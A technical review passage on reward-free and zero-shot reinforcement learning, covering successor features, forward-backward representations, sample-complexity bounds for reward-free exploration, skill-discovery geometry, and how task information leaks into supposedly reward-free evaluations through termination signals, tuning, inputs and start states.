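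In Craftax, increasing training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the agent's zero-shot score, measured before practice, but lowered its score after practice. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score had stopped improving and the score after practice was much worse. The zero-shot score was therefore a misleading guide to how well the agent would learn from practice.

The likely explanation is that the world model is accurate about familiar situations but poor on the ones needed for further progress. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model gets very good at what the model already covers, and is then harder to change when better behavior turns up in real experience. However, the test isn't perfectly controlled, because the policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates started fresh on a finished world model, while those with 500,000 had trained alongside the model throughout pretraining.

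### Policies for any reward

Keller and colleagues' zero-shot agents still have to train a new policy for each reward, though in imagination. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) sets a stricter standard. After the reward-free phase, the agent must produce a good policy for any reward immediately, using only elementary calculations. Practical methods rely on what the policies for different rewards have in common, because there are far too many possible rewards, even at limited precision, to learn a separate policy for each.

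One approach uses *successor features*. Let φ(s) be a list of features of state s, and let ψ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy can expect in the future. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, then the same weights give the policy's value:

if r(s) = φ(s)·z, then value = ψ·z

Suppose the features record whether a robot is in the kitchen and whether it is in the garden. One policy has expected totals of (3, 1) and another has (1, 4). If only time in the kitchen earns a reward, z is (1, 0), and the policies are worth 3 and 1. If time in the garden earns twice as much as time in the kitchen, z is (1, 2), and the same totals give values of 5 and 9 without running the policies again.

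In the full method, a single policy network takes z as an input and trains on many random values of z. When someone reveals a reward, the program finds the z that best fits a sample of states and their rewards, then passes that z to the network.

This works only if the features can express the reward. On a ring of positions, one feature per position is enough, but so are the sine and cosine of the position's angle, because a weighted sum of the two can peak at any chosen point. In a maze, horizontal and vertical coordinates describe the agent's position perfectly, but a weighted sum of them is always highest at an edge, so no z can send the agent to a particular spot in the middle.

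*Forward-backward representations* remove the need to choose the features separately. The method trains two networks together, and their combined outputs predict how often a policy will visit each state in the future. With a limited number of outputs, the policies can still be exactly optimal only for a limited family of rewards.

Touati and colleagues tested this method and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, using recorded data from ExORL. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score that TD3 reached when trained separately on each task with the same data. The best successor features, which track how easily the agent gets from one state to another, averaged 74%. These percentages measure how well a method uses its data, not how good the data are. On the four-legged robot, for example, even TD3 did badly with the data Proto-RL had collected.

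Later work calls such agents *behavioural foundation models*. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term for agents that can immediately output near-optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. The features may not need to be complicated. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gets competitive results using features trained to predict their own next values and a rule to stop them from all becoming the same.

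### How the agent finds out what the task is

Touati and colleagues revealed the reward through 10,000 samples on most of their tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this isn't zero-shot in the usual sense of doing well at a new task on the first attempt without any data about it. Touati and colleagues called the version with samples "few-shot, zero-planning" and reserved "truly zero-shot" for cases where someone supplies the reward function itself.

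The usual way of fitting z can also fail because it minimises the average squared error over all sampled states. The fit can be accurate on thousands of ordinary states but badly wrong on the few with high rewards, which gives the agent a policy for the wrong task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a correction for this error and for the difference between the states in the data and those the chosen policy visits.

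If rewards can't be calculated in advance, the agent has to look for them. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the agent try out values of z while it acts. At each step, it picks the z with the highest estimated value plus uncertainty bonus. If the features record which region the agent is in, this works much like the usual count bonus, except that the agent uses it to find out what the task is. Bagot and colleagues have tested the idea only on a 9-by-9 grid.

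### Do the chosen tasks decide the ranking?

A weakness of downstream evaluation is that the choice of tasks can determine which method ranks first. Random actions collected the best data for the robot arm but poor data for the walker. Plain prediction error came first in Craftax, but other curiosity rewards led on the control tasks. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared four ordinary reinforcement learning methods and found that even switching between versions of the same tasks could completely reorder them.

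Using a broad set of tasks makes the result less arbitrary, since an intrinsic reward is unlikely to suit all of them by luck, but only if the tasks are really different. The 2021 benchmark has twelve tasks but only three bodies, and the robot arm's four tasks differ only in where the target is. In Keller and colleagues' overall comparison of families, four of the six settings use the walker and two use Craftax. Suppose one method scores 90 in every walker setting and 30 in both Craftax settings, while another scores 60 and 80. The first method has the higher average, 70 to 67, if all six settings count equally, but the lower one, 60 to 70, if the walker and Craftax each count for half.

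Varying what is measured also helps. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) tests its pretrained policy on exploration, adaptation with little experience, fine-tuning with a larger budget, and as a starting point for learning across many tasks. A method that did well on all four would be hard to dismiss as suited to only one test. The policy's designers still had to choose which features of a situation could serve as practice goals, and they acknowledge that this choice favours some later tasks over others.

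Researchers can also generate tasks automatically instead of choosing them by hand. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes zero-shot evaluation as an average over a distribution of tasks that is unknown during training, and suggests training on a mixture of uninformative distributions, such as rewards produced by random neural networks. The experimenter still has to choose the distribution, however, and rewards from random networks rarely match what people want a robot to do. Avoiding that choice would require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward.

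## How much exploration is needed to prepare for any reward?

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues worked out how much exploration such a guarantee requires. Their environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. After the agent has explored for K episodes, someone names a reward function r that pays between 0 and 1 per step. From its records alone, the agent must work out a policy π for which

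V*(r) − V^π(r) ≤ ε

V^π(r) is the policy's average total reward per episode, and V*(r) is the average for the best possible policy. The agent must, with high probability, meet this condition for every r at once. The fewer episodes K an exploration method needs, the better it is.

### Reaching every state that matters

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues first learns to reach each state. For each state and each step of the episode, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then trains on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. This produces a collection of policies that reach each state about as reliably as the environment allows. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and records the trajectories.

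Some states are so hard to reach that collecting enough visits to them could take impractically long. A state is *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it then with probability at least δ, which the algorithm sets to ε/(2SH²). The agent can ignore the rest because they add little to the total loss. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, the chance of reaching each ignored one is below δ, and a mistake there loses at most H in reward. The total loss from ignoring them is therefore below SH × δ × H, which is ε/2. With 100 states, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, δ is 1 in 800,000.

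When r arrives, the agent counts how often each action led to each state, treats these proportions as the true probabilities, and looks for the best policy in the resulting model. With enough data, the model's estimate of a policy's return is within ε of the truth for every policy and every reward. The chosen policy can then be up to 3ε worse than the best one, because the estimate may be ε too low for the best policy and ε too high for the chosen one, and an approximate planner may lose another ε. Running the algorithm with a tolerance of ε/3 keeps the total loss within ε.

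A policy that maximises the entropy of the states it visits would also cover the environment, but in the analysis by Jin and colleagues the amount of exploration it needs grows with S⁵. Entropy hardly changes when the agent neglects a rare state. If the state's share of visits, p, drops from 0.001 to 0.0001, its contribution to entropy, −p ln p, falls by only 0.006, while ln p falls by 2.3. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, therefore aim for a high sum of these logarithms instead. Their agent gets an intrinsic reward of 1/(c + N), where N counts earlier visits and c is a constant. This bonus fades faster than the usual 1/√N. Kolter and Ng's result against fast-fading bonuses concerned agents that were also pursuing a task, whereas here the bonus doesn't compete with a task reward.

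### Why the number of states counts twice

Jin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst environments, any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent given the reward from the start needs only about SAH²/ε², which is fewer by a factor of S.

To see where this factor comes from, consider a single state in which each action leads at random to one of n places. If the agent knows the reward, it needs to estimate only one number for each action, the average reward at the places that action leads to. After N tries, the error in that average is roughly 1/√N, however many places there are. If the agent doesn't know the reward, it needs to estimate the probability of every place. Each error is small, but if the reward turns out to be only at places whose probability the agent overestimated, the errors add up to roughly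 √(n/N). With 100 places and 10,000 tries, the error is about 0.01 for the known reward and 0.1 for the worst unknown one. Reducing the second error to 0.01 takes a million tries, which is n times as many.

The second factor of S comes from having many such states. Jin and colleagues put n of them at the bottom of a branching tree, all leading to the same set of places. A reward function can give the agent a reward for visiting one of these states, so that it has to choose well there. Since any of the n states could be the rewarded one, the agent has to learn the probabilities at all of them.

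### The cost in a small world

Ridel and Cohen settled the harder case, in which the transition probabilities can change from one step of the episode to the next. They proved a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε², which an algorithm published by Ménard and colleagues in 2021 matches. In Ridel and Cohen's construction, the agent can wait before it moves, and the probabilities are different for each departure time, so the agent has about H times as much to learn.

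They also studied *reward-agnostic* exploration, where the eventual reward comes from a limited class fixed in advance. The leading term of the sample complexity is SAH³/ε², the same as for a single known reward. The table compares the formulas for 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1.

| What the agent prepares for | Dynamics | Order of the cost | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward | Can change at each step | S²AH³/ε² | 32 billion |
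| Any reward | Fixed | S²AH²/ε² | 1.6 billion |
| A limited class of rewards | Can change at each step | SAH³/ε² (leading term) | 320 million |
| One known reward | Fixed | SAH²/ε² | 16 million |

At 20 steps each, 32 billion episodes come to 640 billion steps, or 640 times the training of the recent Craftax agents, for a world with only 100 states. The number is so large partly because the tolerance is strict, as 0.1 is half a per cent of the highest possible return. If the agent could lose 2 points instead, the same formula would give 80 million episodes. These are also worst cases. An agent that knows its maze is deterministic would only need to try each of the 400 combinations of state and action once.

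The hundredfold saving for a limited class is not really available at this tolerance, because the bound for Ridel and Cohen's algorithm has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. That term comes to 64 billion episodes here, far more than the leading term's 320 million. The leading term is larger only when ε is below 1/(SH), or 0.0005. At 0.1, the 2021 algorithm has the better guarantee even though it prepares for every reward. The new bound is still far lower than the previous one for limited classes, whose second term would be about 16 quintillion episodes.

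The scale of the rewards also matters when comparing such results. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) shows that about S²A/ε² episodes are enough for fixed dynamics, with H appearing only in the logarithms. The H² in S²AH²/ε² is missing because the paper caps the total reward of an episode at 1 instead of H. On that scale, a tolerance of 0.1 out of 20 becomes 0.005, and the formula again gives 1.6 billion episodes. The result shows that longer episodes barely increase the number needed if one measures the error as a share of the maximum reward.

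### When states share features

Most interesting environments have too many states to list. A *linear* model describes each combination of state and action by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The agent knows the features but not the weights. It can apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features, so the model can handle infinitely many states.

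In this setting, the penalty for not knowing the reward largely disappears. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave a reward-free algorithm that needs a number of episodes with leading term d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that even an agent that knows the reward needs on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Both bounds scale with d². In the hard case behind the lower bound, the agent has a continuous range of actions, and the best one depends on all d unknown weights at once, so the agent must learn all of them even for a single reward.

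This is consistent with the result for separate states. Treating each state separately gives a linear model with d = SA, but that model is especially easy for an agent that knows the reward.

The "no harder" comparison also leaves out the powers of H, the number of steps per episode. With 10 features, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, the leading term of the upper bound for reward-free learning is 32 billion episodes. The lower bound for a known reward is 4 million, which is smaller by a factor of H³, or 8,000. Wagenmaker and colleagues suspect that both bounds can be improved until they meet, but they did not prove it.

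The assumption that the agent knows the features matters more for games. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning under Low-Rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies environments with this linear structure where the agent has to discover the features itself. It proves that the amount of exploration needed must then grow with the number of actions, so with enough actions the problem is strictly harder than the linear one. This is because the agent has to try every action, whereas if it knew the features, it could work out from a few well-chosen actions what the others would do. Even here, the agent starts with a set of candidate features that is assumed to include the right ones.

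### Which policies can skill discovery find?

Jin and colleagues' agent keeps its data and plans a new policy for each reward. Skill discovery instead keeps a collection of policies, which raises the question of whether the collection includes a good policy for any reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) answers this question for methods, such as DIAYN, that maximise the mutual information between skills and states.

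A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, one policy might be the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The points that some policy can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward times the share of time spent there, so for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal. Every corner is also optimal for some reward, so a complete set of skills would need a policy at every corner.

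Maximising mutual information puts every skill at a corner, so each skill is the best possible policy for some reward. But with S states and A actions, it usually finds at most S different skills, while there can be as many as A^S corners (about 10⁶⁰ for 100 states and 4 actions). This limit arises because, at the optimum, all the skills are equally far from their average in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average has S − 1 free numbers and the shared distance is one more, which makes S unknowns. Each skill adds one equation, and more than S equations generally have no solution, unless the shape has unusually many corners at exactly the same distance. Allowing more skills only produces duplicates.

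Training a separate policy to repeat each combination of state and action can miss the optimal policy for some rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states in which none of these policies is optimal for a reward function that rewards two of them equally. Jin and colleagues explore with similar policies, but they use them only to collect data, so none of the policies needs to be optimal for the eventual reward.

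Mutual information between skills and states also gives no incentive to explore, as *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) points out. Two skills that each stay in a different room give one bit, the same as two skills that each patrol a different half of the building.

Theory gives more support for using skills as a starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that starting from the average of the skills' distributions over states minimizes the sum of the lost return and the divergence between the starting and adapted distributions, under the worst possible reward. The proof assumes that the agent can change its distribution over states directly, without exploring or retraining a network, a model they call "somewhat unrealistic".

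Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, studied the related question of whether a state with high empowerment is a good place to wait for an unknown task. They proved that when the number of states is finite and random rewards are distributed alike across them, empowerment sets a minimum for the average return of the best skill. However, a state with a higher minimum can still have a lower return. Suppose an agent in one state can reach either of two places with certainty, which gives one bit of empowerment. From another state, it can aim for any of three places but arrives only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two, which gives 0.66 bits. If the reward at each place is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best skill earns 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second. The second state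 earns more despite its lower empowerment because the extra choice is worth more than the lost precision.

The link can fail completely when states are continuous. An agent may have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills that all end within a millimetre of each other, and a smoothly varying reward will be almost the same for all of them. The link can also fail when some states are more likely to carry rewards than others, because the agent may have excellent control over things that never affect the reward.

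### From lists of states to game screens

The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's choice of evaluation tasks. Unlike a comparison of the evidence two policies collect, it also gives a number of episodes for a stated accuracy. But it is proved for an algorithm and a class of environments, and nobody can confirm it by trying rewards one at a time. In a small simulated world with known probabilities, though, researchers could search for the reward on which an agent does worst.

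The formula is hard to apply to a game played from images because nobody knows S, the number of states. The 8-by-8 images with four brightness levels that Matusch and colleagues used allow about 3 × 10³⁸ different screens. Only a tiny fraction of them ever appear, but if a million did, S² would be a trillion. The proofs also assume that the agent sees the full state, but a single screen often leaves out relevant information.

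The linear results don't depend on the number of states, but they hold only if the game is linear in the chosen features. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying these bounds to an arbitrary deep network's features can create false confidence. He suggests fitting linear value estimates to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on new data grow with episode length. If they do, the features are inadequate. Random and inverse-dynamics features, the usual choices for curiosity, aren't designed to pass this test.

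Worst-case formulas can also be a poor guide to how hard a particular game is, even when the agent knows the reward. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) compared several bounds with the number of steps that two standard deep learning methods, PPO and DQN, needed in practice. Bounds based on the *effective horizon* predicted this number best. The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search before random play is enough to tell good actions from bad ones. It depends on the reward, so nobody can calculate it before the task is known.

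## How does task information reach agents described as reward-free?

In the theory of reward-free exploration, the reward isn't specified until the agent has finished exploring, so it can't influence the exploration. In most experiments, the reward exists from the start, and researchers can see the game's score and usually know what good play looks like. *Task leakage* occurs when information about the extrinsic reward reaches a method described as reward-free, which can happen even when the learning signal contains no extrinsic reward.

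If task information leaks to an agent, it changes what we can conclude from the agent's success. When a robot learns to hop without a task reward, its intrinsic reward alone may have produced the hopping, or another part of the set-up may have encouraged it. Researchers often describe these design choices openly, so the question is usually how much each one contributed.

### The signal that a game has ended

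Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it can leak information about the score. They give the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. This reward doesn't count bricks, but it is enough for a high score in Breakout, because an agent that stays alive longer hits more of them.

If the agent survives n more steps and the learner counts everything afterwards as zero, the return is

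1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a signal that marks the end of each game, surviving 10 more steps is worth 9.6 and surviving 100 more is worth 63.4, so the agent has a strong incentive to stay alive. Without the signal, the learner adds the value of the next game, where the agent again gets 1 per step. Both cases are then worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, and the agent has no incentive to delay its death. If the agent gets 0 on the step when it dies, the values are 99.1 and 99.6, a difference of only half a point instead of 54.

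The same arithmetic applies to any intrinsic reward that is never negative, including prediction error and count bonuses. With the signal, an agent that dies loses all its future intrinsic reward. If the reward is always negative, the agent does best by ending the game as quickly as possible.

In DIAYN, a skill-discovery method, a constant in the reward can determine whether a robot tries to stay upright, even though it doesn't help the discriminator tell skills apart. The reward is log q − log p, where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the agent's current skill and p is the probability of picking that skill. The log q term is never positive, so an agent trained on it alone would gain by ending the episode early unless the discriminator was already certain. Subtracting the constant log p makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than guessing. With four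 skills that the discriminator recognises perfectly, each step gives two bits, and lasting 100 steps instead of 10 raises the discounted return from 19.1 to 126.8 bits.

Burda and colleagues found that their curious agents still avoided dying without the end-of-episode signal, because a new game begins in a place they can already predict. Suppose an agent is getting a curiosity reward of 1 per step and would get nothing for the first 50 steps of a new game. At the same discount factor, dying reduces its discounted return from 100 to 60.5. This incentive comes from the curiosity reward, but it also depends on the designers' decision to send dead players back to the start. It would disappear if every new game began somewhere unfamiliar.

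The signal can also hold an agent back, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, where it made agents using random network distillation too cautious.

To find out how much the signal contributes, researchers can train another agent with the same signal and learning algorithm but a constant reward of 1 per step. If this agent scores as well as the curious one, the curious agent's score is not evidence that curiosity helped.

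### Robots that get back on their feet

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a skill-discovery method of the same name, includes this test. The test uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with two common versions. In the version from Gym, OpenAI's collection of environments, the episode ends as soon as the robot loses its balance. In the DeepMind Control Suite version, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls early on.

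The researchers trained three agents without extrinsic reward on each version. One used DIAYN, one used inverse-dynamics curiosity, and one received a constant reward of 1 per step. The curious agent learned diverse behaviours in both versions, while DIAYN did so only in Gym. The agent with the constant reward earned the highest task reward in Gym by learning to stand and balance.

The experiment used task reward as a rough measure of how diverse the behaviours were. This is a poor measure for Gym's Hopper, whose task reward includes a bonus at every step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still can outscore one with a wide range of skills. The experiment does show that ending the episode after a fall is enough to produce a high score. A high score in this environment is therefore weak evidence that a skill-discovery method has discovered any skills.

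In the original DIAYN experiments on Gym's Hopper, the robot learned a variety of moving skills. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained DIAYN on the Control Suite version of Hopper and got mostly frozen poses. They show eight of the 20 skills, and in each one the robot moves straight into a fixed position. This makes sense given the reward, since the discriminator can easily tell one pose from another. *CIC* reports the same kind of frozen poses from DIAYN on the two-legged walker and the four-legged robot.

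The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ending episodes early, because the Control Suite's Hopper also has an extra body segment and an extra joint. Voelcker and colleagues also trained agents on the task reward in both versions. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task in Gym but struggled in the Control Suite. Two algorithms that learn a model of the environment did at least as well as SAC in Gym but earned nothing in the Control Suite. When the group stopped Gym's episodes from ending early, SAC and one of the model-based algorithms did about as well as before. Early endings therefore explain little of the gap between versions for those two algorithms, and the difference in bodies may explain part of the gap for DIAYN.

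A cleaner test would use the same robot body and separate two effects of ending an episode. The termination signal makes the learner count all reward after a fall as zero. The reset puts the robot back on its feet, so the agent collects almost no experience of lying on the floor. Researchers could switch the signal and the reset on and off independently, giving four versions of the experiment. Burda and colleagues removed only the signal, since their games still restarted after a death.

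Touati and colleagues mention that critics dispute whether DIAYN and APS, a related method, are unsupervised, because their training used end-of-episode signals. Whether this objection holds depends on the environment. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, the signal carries no information about balance. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo trained an agent called ULEE on goals it set for itself. Episodes ended when the agent reached its goal, so the signal depended on that goal rather than on later tasks.

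World models can also introduce task information by predicting whether an episode will continue. In Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, every version of the world model learned to make this prediction. This should make little difference in the Control Suite, where episodes have a fixed length. In Craftax, where the player can die, an exploring policy that uses the prediction has a reason to avoid death even in places where it has little left to learn. Training the same agents with the prediction fixed at "continues" would measure the effect.

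### Why tuning is also a search for reward

Suppose a researcher trains 20 curiosity-driven agents, each with a different learning rate or feature size, and keeps the one with the highest game score. Although none of the agents received the score, the researcher's selection is trial-and-error learning with the score as the reward.

The researcher's search is also easier than the agent's would have been. In a game with sparse rewards, an agent trained on the score may go thousands of steps without feedback. The researcher gets a total score after every run, so even a few lucky points are enough to rank one setting above another.

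Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, argue that a large search over settings "can be considered an exploration by itself". The best settings may steer the agent towards the solution, so some of the exploration credited to the method may come from the search. Their agents also learned from extrinsic reward, so the results don't measure the size of this effect in reward-free training. The argument still applies there if someone picks settings by comparing scores.

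Part of the benefit of such a search is luck. Suppose the 20 settings are equally good, and their scores vary around 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 687. If the researcher reruns the winning setting with new random seeds, it will average 500. Reporting only results from new seeds removes this bias.

Using new seeds doesn't remove the steering that Schäfer and colleagues describe. In a building with 64 doors and a prize behind one of them, each of 64 settings might make a curious agent favour a different door. A search over the settings finds the one that leads to the prize, and that setting will keep finding it with any seed. Choosing one of 64 settings conveys at most six bits (log₂ 64) of information about the task, which is enough here to identify the door. The researcher doesn't have to specify the steps to the door, because the agent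 has already learned them.

Researchers can check whether tuning has steered an agent toward a task by choosing its settings on one task and testing them on another with a conflicting reward. For example, they could tune a robot's curiosity by how well it runs backwards, then measure how well it runs forwards. If tuning on forward running gives a much better result than tuning on backward running, some of the success came from the tuning. Researchers could also choose settings by a measure that ignores the task reward, such as state coverage, but they would have to justify that measure.

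Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. The best of many saved copies of an agent can score much higher than the last one, as in the peak scores reported for BYOL-Explore. Researchers making a claim about what a finished agent can do should decide in advance which copy to evaluate.

### What researchers disclose about tuning

Three studies of reward-free pretraining describe different practices.

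| Study | What guided the choice of settings | What limited the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Touati and colleagues | Later-task performance on the walker, with one set of recorded data | The same settings for every method, and for every task outside the maze |
| *CIC* | A search over tasks for the settings taken from the 2021 benchmark, and later-task scores for its own design | Settings mostly shared with the rival methods |
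| *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* | Performance on training tasks with extrinsic reward | Separate test tasks, separate seeds and no look at ULEE's fine-tuning results |

Touati and colleagues tuned their settings by hand rather than running a full search for each method and task, partly because of the computation required and partly because such a search would come too close to training with reward.

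Their forward-backward representations did better overall than the best successor features. If tuning on the walker explained this lead, the lead should be largest on the walker, but it is larger on the two bodies they didn't use for tuning. With the same source of data that they used for tuning, their method averages 654 on the walker's four tasks and the best successor features average 613. The averages are 606 and 505 on the four-legged robot, and 513 and 242 on a running robot called the cheetah. These averages are recalculated from the scores they published for each task and aren't in their paper.

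*CIC* compared four versions of its intrinsic reward on eight tasks with the walker and the four-legged robot. The average scores were 0.62, 0.71, 0.77 and 0.78, and the paper adopted the highest-scoring version. All eight tasks also count towards the main result, so that result isn't a fully independent test of the design. But the choice of reward version can't explain all of CIC's advantage, because CIC also had the highest score on each of the four robot-arm tasks, which weren't part of this comparison. Its average on those tasks was 150, compared with 136 for Proto-RL, its closest rival.

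A weaker form of selection affects all nine methods in that study. They all use the learning algorithm DDPG, partly because earlier work had shown it performed well on Control Suite tasks when trained with reward. This choice gives the agents very little task information, but it means task performance influenced the set-up before reward-free training began.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, by Pappalardo, gives the most detailed account. While ULEE practised on its own goals, Pappalardo monitored its performance on tasks with extrinsic rewards and used the results to choose settings. These tasks came from the training set, and the reported tests used other tasks. However, both sets came from the same pool of a million combinations of goals, rules and objects, with 100,000 reserved for testing. Tuning could therefore favour skills suited to the general kinds of task in the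 pool, such as holding an object or placing it next to another, but not skills suited to the particular test tasks.

Pappalardo also tuned the comparison methods, which for DIAYN included choosing the fine-tuning settings by performance on tasks with reward. ULEE's fine-tuning used the same settings as its pretraining. If this difference biased the fine-tuning comparison, it probably helped DIAYN, so it doesn't explain why ULEE did better.

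### Inputs that point towards the task

The experimenter can also influence an agent by choosing what it observes or what its intrinsic reward depends on. For example, DIAYN could learn frozen poses on Hopper because its discriminator received the state of the whole body. If the discriminator received only the robot's horizontal position, it could not distinguish poses held in the same place, so the skills would have to take the robot to different places. The robot might then learn to hop without a task reward, but the experimenter would already have decided that travelling mattered.

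Touati and colleagues describe a real case of this kind from earlier work with forward-backward representations. One of the two networks received images, while the network that represents possible goals received only the agent's horizontal and vertical position. The method could then handle any reward that depended on position. The restriction reveals that the reward will depend on position, but not which position will be rewarded. Touati and colleagues present it as prior knowledge and expect that large problems will need some form of it.

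Restricting the information in an agent's goals can help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent whose goals contain only positions can't represent the goal of holding a key. Researchers can reveal this effect by also testing the agent on tasks that depend on the omitted information.

ULEE provides the clearest measurement of how much these choices matter. Pappalardo described the agent's possible goals either as the number of each kind of object on the grid or as the grid's exact layout, including the agent's position. The training method was otherwise the same. The table shows the average return on some unfamiliar tasks after brief adaptation, averaged over four training runs.

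| Task | Random actions | ULEE with object counts | ULEE with exact layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the door blocked | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Cross it from a random position | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

With object counts, the agent learned to deal with doors and objects, but with exact layouts it did little or no better than random actions on the same tasks. This is probably because the agent must act on an object to change the counts, while reaching an exact layout often takes little more than moving to the right square. The layout version had higher averages in the empty rooms, but these differences are within the variation between runs.

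Neither description contains a task reward, and Pappalardo calls the choice a source of "inductive bias", a built-in preference for some solutions. The effect can also fade with training. In one set of grid worlds, agents with object counts had an early advantage when later trained on many rewarded tasks, but it was negligible after five billion steps.

The choice of description becomes a problem if a researcher picks object counts after seeing that the test involves doors. Choosing the description before choosing the test tasks would prevent this, and reporting results for several descriptions would show how much the results depend on the choice.

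In the same system, the policy received only a 5-by-5 area around the agent, while the parts that proposed goals and checked whether the agent had reached them used the full state of the grid. Only the policy was tested, so the extra information could help only by giving it better goals to practise on. DIAYN's discriminator also used the full state, so comparing the two methods is still reasonable. But ULEE might not achieve the same results in a real building, where nobody has a complete and current record of every object. Retraining it with goals based only on what the policy can observe would measure how much the extra information helped.

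The choice of variables mattered in the same way for the empowerment agents that kicked a ball or collected items in Craftax. Their results show what empowerment can do after a person has identified the important part of the world, which is an easier problem than having the agent learn which part is important.

### Start states and actions

An agent's starting point can matter as much as what it sees. If every episode begins beside a locked door with the key nearby, even an agent that explores poorly will often find the key. Repeating the same starting layout can also help an agent that remembers earlier episodes. In Pappalardo's main experiments, the layout stayed the same across all of an agent's episodes on one task, whereas the standard version draws a new one for each episode. An agent that found a useful object in its first episode could go straight back to it in the next. Pappalardo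 reports this change, and the tests in the table above used the standard settings for their environments.

The action set also contains human knowledge. Crafter has a single action for placing a table, which a person designed because tables are useful. It works whenever the player has enough wood and a free space. Pappalardo's grid worlds have six actions, so an agent acting at random picks each one about once every six steps. If picking up an object required an exact sequence of five of these actions, random play would succeed on average once in 7,776 attempts. An agent with the same curiosity would get very different results in the two versions.

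The choice of actions can also give a robot information about its task. In a juggling task, for example, a ready-made "hit the ball" action would give the agent a lot of information about how to juggle. Burda and colleagues instead replaced the continuous controls in their juggling task with five levels in each of two directions, which gave the agent 25 possible actions. This made the task easier to explore without adding any information about how to juggle.

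Researchers can measure much of this by running an agent that acts at random, with the same start states, resets and actions. In Crafter, random actions unlock more than two achievements per episode, so a curious agent shouldn't get credit for the first two. This comparison can miss some effects, since a helpful starting position may matter only to an agent that has learned to move purposefully. Moving the start or shuffling the objects would test for that.

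### Rewards that stay in the data

Recorded experience intended for reward-free training often includes the task reward for each step. This is harmless if the learning program never uses the rewards, and it can be harmless even if the program does. For example, Keller and colleagues trained a reward predictor for their zero-shot tests but prevented its errors from changing the world model or the exploring policy, so the reward could affect the test but not the exploration.

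Without that block, the predictor could have had a large influence. Suppose one network produces the features for both the reward predictor and the curiosity reward. Predicting points in Montezuma's Revenge requires features that represent keys. The curiosity reward then depends more on keys, so the agent attends to them more, even though its reward never includes points. Keller and colleagues did let the predicted reward change the world model later, during practice on a known task, but this wasn't leakage because the reward-free phase was over.

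Deleting the recorded rewards from a dataset doesn't always remove the task information, because the behavior of the agent that collected the data can also reveal the task. If that agent was trained to reach a maze's exit, most of its recordings will end there, and a new agent could learn from this pattern alone that the exit is important.

Comparing a reward-free agent with one trained on reward isn't leakage either, as long as nothing passes from the second agent to the first. Touati and colleagues openly used TD3's scores as an estimate of the best achievable result. TD3 was trained with task rewards, so it shouldn't be treated as another reward-free method. Tuning the reward-free agent's network on TD3's results, or adding TD3's experience to the recordings, would be leakage.

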